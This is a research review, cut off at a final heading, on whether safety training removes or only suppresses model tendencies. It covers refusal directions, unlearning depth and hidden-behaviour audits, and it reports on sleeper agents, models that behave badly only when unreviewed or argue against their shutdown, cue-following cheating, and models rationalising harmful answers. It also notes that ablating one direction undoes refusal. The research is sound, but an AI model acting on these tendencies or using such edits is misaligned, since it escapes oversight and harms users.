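A model that has lost a tendency and one that only holds it back can give the same answers, so researchers also look inside models for what training changed. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If a coding model has stopped overwriting tests, its activations may still contain a signal for "this test could be overwritten", but an honest model that understands the code would probably have that signal too. Similarly, a model must represent a request as harmful to refuse it, so a signal for harm is no evidence that the model still tends to comply.

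### What a probe can show

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict whether a concept is present. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this by training probes on random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

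Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the model contains the information, which it may not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the correct answer in 73.9% of cases where the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such a test on Gemma-2-9B, with a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The researchers split the probe into many features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of those answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. A probe for cheating could likewise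 be accurate while relying mostly on features that have little effect on whether the model cheats.

### The refusal direction and its revisions

Refusal is the prohibition that researchers have studied most closely in this way. Arditi and colleagues reported the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then took the difference:

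$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Researchers needed interventions to link $r$ to refusal, because the direction could equally have represented recognising harm. Adding $r$ to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga, and removing $r$ made models stop refusing harmful ones. These results show that a small edit can undo refusal training. Later papers often cite them as evidence that the training is shallow, but they don't show that an unedited model is close to complying.

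The direction doesn't work equally well in every model, as Gupta and colleagues found when deleting it *raised* refusals in Qwen. It may also combine several signals. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked at what refusal training changes instead of comparing two kinds of request. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests in disguise, which cut the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. They then compared its activations before and after training, using the best linear approximation of the change:

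$$h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. Splitting $W - I$ into perpendicular directions, ordered by size, shows how many separate changes the training made. After SFT, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers, but several contributed around the 20th layer.

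The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it eliminated the refusals the training had taught. Some smaller directions responded to features of the disguise, such as a fictional setting or a role for the model to play. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing one type of disguised request but not others. So part of what the model learned was tied to particular disguises, which is one way context-bound compliance can arise.

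*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacked an ability. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused harmful and harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, alongside other features that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

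### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Pan and colleagues point out that their comparison can't reveal anything the model had before the training, such as the ability to recognise toxic content. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied that earlier stage in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, using copies of Olmo 3 that its developers saved throughout training.

A probe could tell moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy in all 25 copies of the model tested, including those from early pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the directions that represent moral content had almost stopped changing. Post-training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and otherwise left them unchanged. By contrast, when Reblitz-Richardson compared the finished model's refusal direction with the nearest equivalent before post-training, their cosine similarity was only 0.155, where 1 means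 identical and 0 means unrelated, so post-training had built most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the moral representation between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of it changed the model's moral judgements more, but swapping anything beyond a single direction for harm had little further effect on its refusals. This causal result comes from one model, and similar tests suggest that Llama's refusals depend on a broader range of moral content.

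*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation in a multilingual model, tested in English and several Indian languages. A signal for harm appeared in the middle layers in every language. The change that accompanied refusal grew towards the last layers and pointed in a nearly unrelated direction (cosine at most 0.10). The model could therefore detect harm in all of these languages and still refuse less often in some of them. This weakens the explanation that models refuse less in some languages because they fail to recognise what the user wants, although the harm signal was stronger in English.

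The separation matters to developers because the two failures produce the same refusal rate but need different repairs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which builds on a similar 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues, notes that a model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data. If the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it, developers need to repair the link between detection and action.

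### How different training methods build a refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods of teaching refusal to models that had only been pretrained: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training similar to DPO. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

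The results for Gemma show how different the outcomes could be:

| Training | Harmful answers to adversarial requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |

In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose only gradually after SFT with reasoning.

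Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method and not just the data, but the data weren't fully matched. The two SFT methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built from the safety data. This mismatch makes ORPO's low rate of harmful answers hard to interpret. It matters less for the directions, because SFT and ORPO produced the more similar directions despite using different data.

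The researchers used activation patching to find out which parts of a model produce a refusal. They ran the model on a harmful request and a matched harmless one, copied one component's activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the tendency to refuse changed. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect after SFT. After SFT with reasoning, the largest effect came from one of the blocks that process each token separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many such blocks. In Qwen, these blocks had the largest effect whatever the training method, so the model's architecture mattered too.

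The details for individual components are less certain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled requests, the ranking of components in Gemma after SFT and ORPO changed considerably. Two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions also differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, refusing in one run and complying in the other.

They also tried strengthening refusal by pushing activations along the refusal direction. This hardly affected Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge, but at the strongest setting it reduced the accuracy of the Llama model trained with SFT from 35.5% to zero. Refusal in Llama evidently shares activations with other abilities, so an edit aimed at refusal can damage them too.

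### Can training hide a safety mechanism?

Training can also hide behaviour that developers want to keep. Many models become less safe after further training in a specialism such as mathematics or medicine. Wang's explanation, in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, is that "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it".

In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, including versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The Llama version gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests in one benchmark, and the Qwen version to 45%. When the researchers disabled the neurons most specific to reasoning, harmful answers became much rarer. Disabling a random 20% of neurons made no difference.

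The researchers then trained small add-on weights in roughly every fifth layer for 300 steps. On harmful requests, the training made the model's activations resemble those of the copy that had its reasoning neurons disabled and received a safety reminder. On other prompts, it kept the activations as they were. The training used no examples of refusals.

| Model | Specialism | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Score in the specialism |
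|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 33% | 0% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 45% | 1% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Reasoning | 43% | 0% | 93% → 91% |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | Medicine | 66% | 6% | 77% → 74% |

The reasoning models still refused only 3–4% of harmless requests. Fine-tuning on more than 50,000 harmful prompts paired with safe, reasoned answers worked less well. After this training, 27% of R1-Llama-8B's answers were still harmful, and its mathematics score had fallen from 88% to 63%.

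These are impressive results for a repair, but I doubt that they show a hidden refusal mechanism in every case. Li and colleagues say that the R1 models, unlike OpenThinker, did not start from safety-trained models, yet the same light training worked equally well on both. The specialist training may therefore have preserved the recognition of harm, which in Olmo 3 comes from pretraining, and the new training may have linked that recognition to refusal.

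OpenThinker is a better case for masking because it started from a model that had learned to refuse. Even there, a fair test would apply the same light training to a similar model without safety training and see whether it took longer. Disabling the neurons also gives some evidence for masking, since it adds no new behaviour, but Li and colleagues tested this only on the two R1 models.

### Is unlearned knowledge gone?

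Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, so it is the kind of prohibition most directly aimed at removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes methods that change only a model's output, methods that weaken its internal representation of the knowledge, and true forgetting, which the survey describes as an open challenge.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) developed a score to tell these apart. They used a small Llama model and facts about invented authors, which no model could have learned elsewhere. They needed three versions of the model: one that had learned all the facts, one that had never seen the facts to be forgotten, and one that had learned all the facts and then gone through unlearning.

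They copied the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the fully taught model and measured how much less likely the right answer became. If the knowledge was still in those activations, the taught model could use it and the answer stayed likely. They then did the same with activations from the never-taught model, and compared the two falls in the answer's log-probability:

$$\text{share erased} = \frac{\text{fall with the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{fall with the never-taught model's activations}}$$

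A share of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are no more use than those of a model that never knew the fact. In one example, the answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearning method was a form of DPO that favoured "I don't know" over the right answer. At layer 13 the falls were 0.299 and 1.299, so the training had erased 23% of the knowledge there. A simpler method, which converts each layer's activations straight into predicted words, gave a very different result:

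| Layer | Share erased, by direct conversion | Share erased, by patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 11 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 13 | 100% | 23.0% |
| 15 (last) | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Overall score | 80.1% | 20.9% |

Training had changed the form of the information in the middle layers, so direct conversion missed it, but the taught model's later layers could still use it. Failing to find information in a model's activations therefore does not prove that it is gone.

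Unlearning went much deeper in some cases than in others. One model trained by SFT to answer "I don't know" scored only 0.076 overall, with 0.624 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a yes or no, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a person's name. A model trained to give plausible alternative answers scored 0.816, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models that had never seen the facts from models that had.

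A low score still doesn't show that the unlearned model can use what is left, because the taught model does the reading. Lee and colleagues also retrained the models on the forgotten facts for one pass. The unlearned models recovered their answers far faster than the never-taught model learned them, which points to suppression.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a larger model, Yi-6B, recovered quickly from unlearning. One method lowered its accuracy on the text to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and brief retraining on that text brought it back to about 77%. More aggressive or repeated unlearning could do permanent damage, but usually to the model's other knowledge as well. They found one case where the damage looked both permanent and confined to the target.

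Other studies help explain why the knowledge often survives. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts about an invented author could no longer produce the usual sentence giving the author's name, but it usually filled in the name correctly when given the rest of the sentence. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed activations in the first two-thirds of the layers and mainly altered the later ones. This fits with suppression near the output, but similar activations are weak evidence that knowledge remains. Lee and colleagues found that a related similarity measure was poor at distinguishing models that had seen the facts from models that had not.

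### Banning words without any training

A model can also avoid a word without losing the idea behind it. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played the game Taboo in Italian, describing a target word without using five related words. The researchers imposed these bans during use, not training, but the results allow a comparison of bans at different depths.

With no ban, 34.0% of Gemma-3-4b's descriptions happened to follow the rules. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, and blocking them during generation raised it to 98.5%. The researchers also tried to suppress the words inside the model by finding the feature that responded most strongly to each one and pushing the activations away from those features, without telling the model which words were forbidden. Only 55.7% of these descriptions followed the rules.

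The internal ban was the weakest, although the researchers had chosen features that clearly responded to the forbidden words. The same gap between representing something and controlling behaviour appeared with the truth probe. The test used only one feature per word at a single layer, so a broader intervention might do better. Blocking a word during generation kept it out of the text almost perfectly but left the model's internal concept intact, much as shallow unlearning does.

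### Finding a hidden behaviour by training a few weights

Activations alone seldom settle whether a tendency is still live, so some researchers test how readily a model takes a behaviour up again. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on open examples of an unwanted behaviour while letting only a small random share of the trainable weights change. Their idea was that a model that already has the behaviour somewhere needs fewer changes to show it everywhere. They measured this as

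$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share of the weights}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

They first tested the method on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. Each of five models had a different flaw, such as leaving out obvious risks or arguing against its own shutdown, and showed it only when its instructions stated that nobody would review its answers. Five control models behaved well either way. Ten standard prompting methods, used without that statement, could not distinguish the flawed models from the controls.

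Training 5% of the weights separated all five pairs and could also identify which flaw a model had. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as if all the weights had been trainable, but not the other models' behaviours. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, which none of the five learned well at this setting.

The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours built by other researchers. The training examples in these tests were related to the hidden behaviours but didn't match them exactly, so an auditor may not need to guess a behaviour precisely. But Kane and colleagues chose these seven models partly because their behaviours were clearly visible, and subtler behaviours may be harder to find.

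The most realistic test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it had no means of running. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that led to this claim, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

Kane and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that the model has no such tendencies. Suppression could also explain them, because developers commonly train models not to abuse users or recommend hard drugs, and strong suppression can slow relearning, as it did with the simplest rules of the artificial grammar. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a copy of Qwen without that training.

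The method has mostly found behaviours that still appear in some setting, which makes it a promising test for context-bound compliance. We don't yet know whether it can find a tendency that a prohibition has suppressed in every setting. It also requires examples of the behaviour an auditor is looking for, and doesn't reveal what triggers that behaviour. The share of weights used matters too. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if all the weights are used, the flawed models and the controls look alike. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour, so an auditor can't yet rely on a negative result to clear a model.

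## Do later training and the order of training undo a prohibition?

Training usually continues after a model learns a prohibition. Developers teach it new skills, customers adapt it to their own work, and some of its answers become training data for the next model. Any of these steps could weaken the prohibition, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Three effects are easy to confuse here. Training on the same data in a different order can produce a different model. Two runs with the same stages can also end differently by chance, so researchers repeat them with different random seeds. Both of these effects are usually called path dependence. The third effect, data reuse, passes a behaviour from one model to the next through training on text that the first model generated.

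### Removing flaws that researchers had implanted

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved when given a hidden trigger, and the behaviour survived every kind of safety training they tried. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still cites the result as evidence that such training is shallow. In a newer experiment, which its researchers describe as ongoing, five methods of removing a known flaw produced much more varied results.

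The researchers used SFT to give separate copies of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B one of three flaws. Each flaw was a tendency to follow a certain cue placed before a multiple-choice question: a snippet of code that revealed the answer the grader would accept, a block of metadata containing an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. After training, the models followed the cue at least 98.5% of the time and almost never mentioned it.

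The cleanup used questions with the same cues, now paired with correct answers. Besides SFT, DPO and GRPO, the researchers tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and SDFT, in which a version of the model acts as the teacher. The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the rate at which the model followed the cue, averaged over the three flaws.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
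|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69 | 92 | 89 |
| GRPO | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| PPO | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| SDFT | 3 | 35 | Not tested |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 |

SFT worked in all nine combinations of model and flaw, with an average fall of 83 points. DPO failed in eight of the nine and produced a 68-point fall in the other, the metadata flaw in GPT-OSS-20B. The summary figures don't always match the detailed results. For example, the reported average for SDFT is 16%, but the six results behind it average 19%.

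They also say that SFT erased the flaws. In a control experiment, cleaned models followed the cue 26–34% of the time, compared with 33–44% for models that had never had the flaw. These figures seem to come from Qwen, but another table lists much lower rates for the original Qwen, 19.3% for the code cue and 13.3% for the metadata cue. Compared with those rates, the cleaned model still followed both cues too often. Even a perfect match wouldn't establish removal, because the researchers didn't test whether the cleaned model would relearn the flaw faster than a model that had never had it.

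The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, already followed the cues 88.5–98% of the time before the researchers modified it, so they had implanted very little. SFT reduced the rate to about 10%. This tests an ordinary prohibition better than the researchers intended, because the tendency to follow the cues came from the model's normal training.

A plausible explanation for DPO's failure is that it rewards only an increase in the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so the preferred answer can stay rare. Suppose training raises the probability of the honest answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The ratio of honest to cheating answers has risen a thousandfold, and with DPO's scaling parameter set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.001. The loss then barely pushes the model further, even though it still cheats 999 times in 1,000. In 36 other runs on the smaller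 models with different settings, DPO lowered the cheating rate by 0.6 points in one run and not at all in the other 35.

The DPO results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to trust. The reported loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss can't be negative, so the researchers may have used another formula or plotted another quantity.

The researchers call the flaws toy-scale and say the cleanup had an unrealistic advantage because they knew exactly what had gone wrong. SFT overwrote the flaw using the same kind of question that had taught it. A developer usually has only general safety data and doesn't know which cue to include. A penalty for moving far from the flawed model also held back the reinforcement learning methods.

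### Why the same training worked in one run and failed in another

Results varied most between random seeds in reinforcement learning. On Llama, GRPO reduced the code flaw by 82 and 77 points with two seeds but did not reduce it with a third. PPO reduced the metadata flaw by 98, 96 and 32 points across three seeds. Neither method reduced deference to the invented authority by more than a negligible amount in any model.

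The cause lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose a cheating answer scores −1 and an honest one +1, and the model writes eight answers to a question. If all eight cheat, their average is −1, and each answer's advantage is −1 − (−1) = 0. The model has just received the worst possible score eight times, and it learns nothing. If one of the eight is honest, the average becomes

$$\frac{7 \times (-1) + 1}{8} = -0.75$$

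The honest answer's advantage is then 1 + 0.75 = +1.75, and each cheating answer's is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Training now makes honest answers more likely, so later groups contain more of them, which can increase honesty further.

Whether training succeeds depends on the model producing a first honest answer. If the model answers honestly once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains an honest answer only about 0.8% of the time. In every failed run, the logged advantages were zero at every step. A larger penalty would have made no difference, since eight answers that each score −100 also have advantages of zero.

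The researchers sampled 30 groups from several flawed models to look for honest answers. At ordinary settings, they found none in the Llama model with the seed that usually succeeded or in the one with the seed where GRPO failed. A developer could not have told these two models apart beforehand, and a few lucky samples early in training probably explain their different outcomes. When the sampling was made much more random, two or three of the 30 groups from Llama contained an honest answer, and none from Qwen did.

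Training with more random sampling removed the metadata flaw completely in one GRPO setting with eight answers per group, but not at all with 16. The researchers suggest that the extra answers diluted the signal. But a larger group is more likely to contain an honest answer, and results elsewhere differed a lot between seeds, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

### What harmless training did to the cleaned models

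The researchers expected ordinary training to bring the flaws back. After each cleanup, they trained the two smaller models further on new questions, without trying to restore the flaw. The table shows how often the models followed the cue, averaged over 12 combinations of flaw, model and source of questions.

| Cleanup method | Before further training | After further SFT | After further DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
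| SFT | 47.3% | 32.7% | 51.5% |
| DPO | 88.7% | 36.1% | 95.6% |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 34.9% | 73.3% |
| PPO | 66.9% | 35.4% | 69.8% |
| SDFT | 81.9% | 35.5% | 86.2% |

Further SFT lowered the rate to about a third however well the cleanup had worked, so the last stage mattered more than the one before it. Further DPO raised the rate slightly each time, and further GRPO lowered it by up to 14 points. Harmless training therefore didn't generally revive the flaws, though in most cases the cleanup had left much of them in place.

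The first row also casts doubt on the cleanup. The earlier results imply that the two smaller models followed the cue about 20% of the time after SFT, but here they start at 47.3%. The researchers don't explain the gap. Some of it may come from the added questions, which included a second set of school science problems. If so, SFT's success carried over only partly to new material.

GPT-OSS-20B was the exception. DPO had cut the rate of its metadata flaw from 99.0% to 31.0%, the method's only real success. Further DPO on ordinary questions raised the rate to 90.5%, close to the untouched model's 88.5%. This is a clear case of suppression, because harmless training was enough to bring the flaw back.

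### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

That return fits a general claim by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are "elastic" and tend to go back to what they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them. Their comparison is with two springs joined end to end. Pull on the pair, and the weaker spring stretches more. A large dataset acts like a stiff spring and a small one like a weak spring:

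$$|D_i| \times \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is how far the disturbance moves the model's predictions away from that dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, new training should damage the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model during SFT, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones was easier. It gave a lower training loss in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less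 safe. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

The second test is weaker evidence than it looks that models tend to revert towards their pretrained state. The unsafe examples pushed the models in that direction anyway, and a model far from its new target usually moves quickly at first. The theory also treats all the data as one pool, so it doesn't account for the order of training.

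Training on unrelated, harmless data is a fairer test, and it often weakens earlier training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) further trained two alignment-trained versions of Qwen3-32B on harmless data. The unwanted behaviour rose back towards the original model's level in both. It rose less in the version that had also gone through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, which in this case used documents about how the model should behave. This comparison used only one run.

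The choice of harmless data also affects how far the model reverts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, traces most of the reversion to examples whose answers differ sharply from the safe model's own outputs, and a developer could leave those examples out.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less drift in an experiment with agents. It used 144 simulated tasks, each scored from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg at first, but asked for the dose after safety training with DPO.

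Plaut then trained four such models on helpfulness and measured how much of the safety gain was left:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

When safety training came first, the safety gains had an average persistence of 0.84 over the four models, with three seeds each. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.5 and safety training alone gave 2.5, a model with that persistence would score 2.34 after both. When helpfulness training came first, the helpfulness gains almost disappeared, with an average persistence of 0.11 or 0.04 depending on the settings.

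Both orders therefore ended near the result of safety training alone, which contradicts the idea that the last stage of training determines the outcome. One reason may be that the original models had more to learn about safety than about helpfulness. One of the two judges gave them only 1.4–1.7 for safety but 2.2–2.7 for helpfulness. Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Even so, a learned precaution such as asking before acting can evidently persist through later training that doesn't reward it.

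### The effect of order alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of order, because the stages differed in content as well as position. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) came closest in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took copies of a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and trained each copy on two blocks of 500 million tokens. One block was filtered web text, and the other was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. They trained half of the copies on the safety text first and the other half on it last.

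All the models then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on general helpfulness, which weakened those refusals as a side effect. The table shows how many points each group lost on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
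| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The data were identical, so the difference comes from order. In the main experiment, where each model was trained on only one block, the safety-text models refused no more often than the others after SFT, so a developer testing them at that point would have had no reason to prefer either. The protection also appeared when GRPO replaced DPO. Training models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered refusal by 16.9 points in the web-text models and 6.1 points in the safety-text models, though both learned the arithmetic equally well.

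The effect shrank as the amount of earlier pretraining grew. Safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when it followed 49 billion tokens of other pretraining, 3.0 points when it followed 504 billion, and about 0.5 when it followed 4 trillion. The safety text was equal to about 1% of the earlier training in the first case and 0.01% in the last. Keeping the 1% share at 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text, and nobody has tested whether that would work.

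The models that kept their refusals also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful their answers were. The safety text mostly preserved the models' tendency to refuse, and did much less to preserve their ability to tell which requests to refuse.

The order of training matters for skills too. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with equal accuracy after different training responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning. An earlier stage changes which answers a model produces, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. In the extreme case, the cheating models that never produced an honest answer had none to be rewarded for.

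*SafeWork-R1* (2025) found that its model tended to forget its safety training during later training on complex tasks, so the developers trained general ability first and then trained safety and ability together.

### Putting safety into pretraining

If models drift back towards their pretraining, developers could try to make pretraining safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They then tested the models on dilemmas, such as how to design their own successor, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice.

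| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| About 1% added stories of misaligned AI | 51% |
| About 1% added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% |

After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on stories about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The stories covered the same situations as some of the test questions, but the effect was about as large on questions with no matching stories (6%, compared with 40% for the ordinary model, before post-training). Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

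A simple drift back doesn't explain why, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories of *misaligned* AI behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly. In the test, models only pick between two described actions, which can be a poor guide to what an agent will do.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested how well the effects of early training last. Some of its models were trained on material about the desired character from the first token of pretraining. Further training on chemistry texts weakened every model's values and resistance to adversarial prompts, but the early-trained models' values remained stronger than the others'. Mixing 5% safety data into the chemistry training restored both the values and the resistance, and this takes much less training than repeating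 pretraining.

The best point in pretraining to introduce safety data depends on whether the model is later fine-tuned and how its text is generated. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models before fine-tuning, while starting at 0% or 20% did best after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With a search method that avoids text the model marks as unsafe, starting at 0% was best both before and after fine-tuning.

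Models that started training on safety data earlier also trained on more of it, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Models pretrained without any harmful text or refusals were the least safe before fine-tuning, which suggests that filtering alone is a poor substitute for explaining what is wrong with a harmful request.

### When later training contradicts the ban

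A small amount of contrary data can undo a great deal of earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trading routes. Some models trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship.

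When the two aims later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The reverse change cut profit-seeking in the other models from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter models still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked them about it would have missed the change.

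The 164 examples had this effect because the other 8,028 in that stage fit both aims and couldn't teach the model which to prefer. The result still counts against any simple rule that the larger dataset wins. It also matters for prohibitions, because a few careless examples in which breaking the rule is rewarded could have the same effect.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a stronger form of contradiction, in which later training rewards the forbidden behaviour itself. They first used documents, SFT and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way and penalised it for answering the undisguised versions.

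| Model | Harmful answers to disguised requests before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Trained on a constitution | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

The character training delayed the rise in harmful answers but didn't prevent it. The delay had little to do with the rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule gave harmful answers 59% of the time after 60 steps. Continuing to reward obedience to the constitution on the other requests slowed the rise, but harmful answers still reached 65% by step 120.

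The constitution-trained models retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a makeshift knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Putting the constitution back in the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 models tested, but most of the damage remained. The models still refused nearly all the plain requests, so this is closer to context-bound compliance than to removal of the ban.

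In a control run relevant to drift, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, so that nothing rewarded harm. The rate still rose from almost zero to about the original model's 8%, then stopped rising. Ordinary training had undone roughly what the character training had added.

The same pattern held for cheating on code. Training in environments with loopholes raised the original model's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. But the later rewards mostly damaged the part of the character they contradicted. On written tasks unlike the coding environments, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. After the training on harmful requests, they lied hardly more than before, while the original model lied more.

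Chance also affected these results. Three constitutions differed only in the reasons they gave for their rules, and repeated runs on one of them with the same reward ended with between 6% and 32% harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues did only one initial training run per constitution, all on the same model, and they call the reward for harmful answers very contrived.

### A habit that passed into the next model's data

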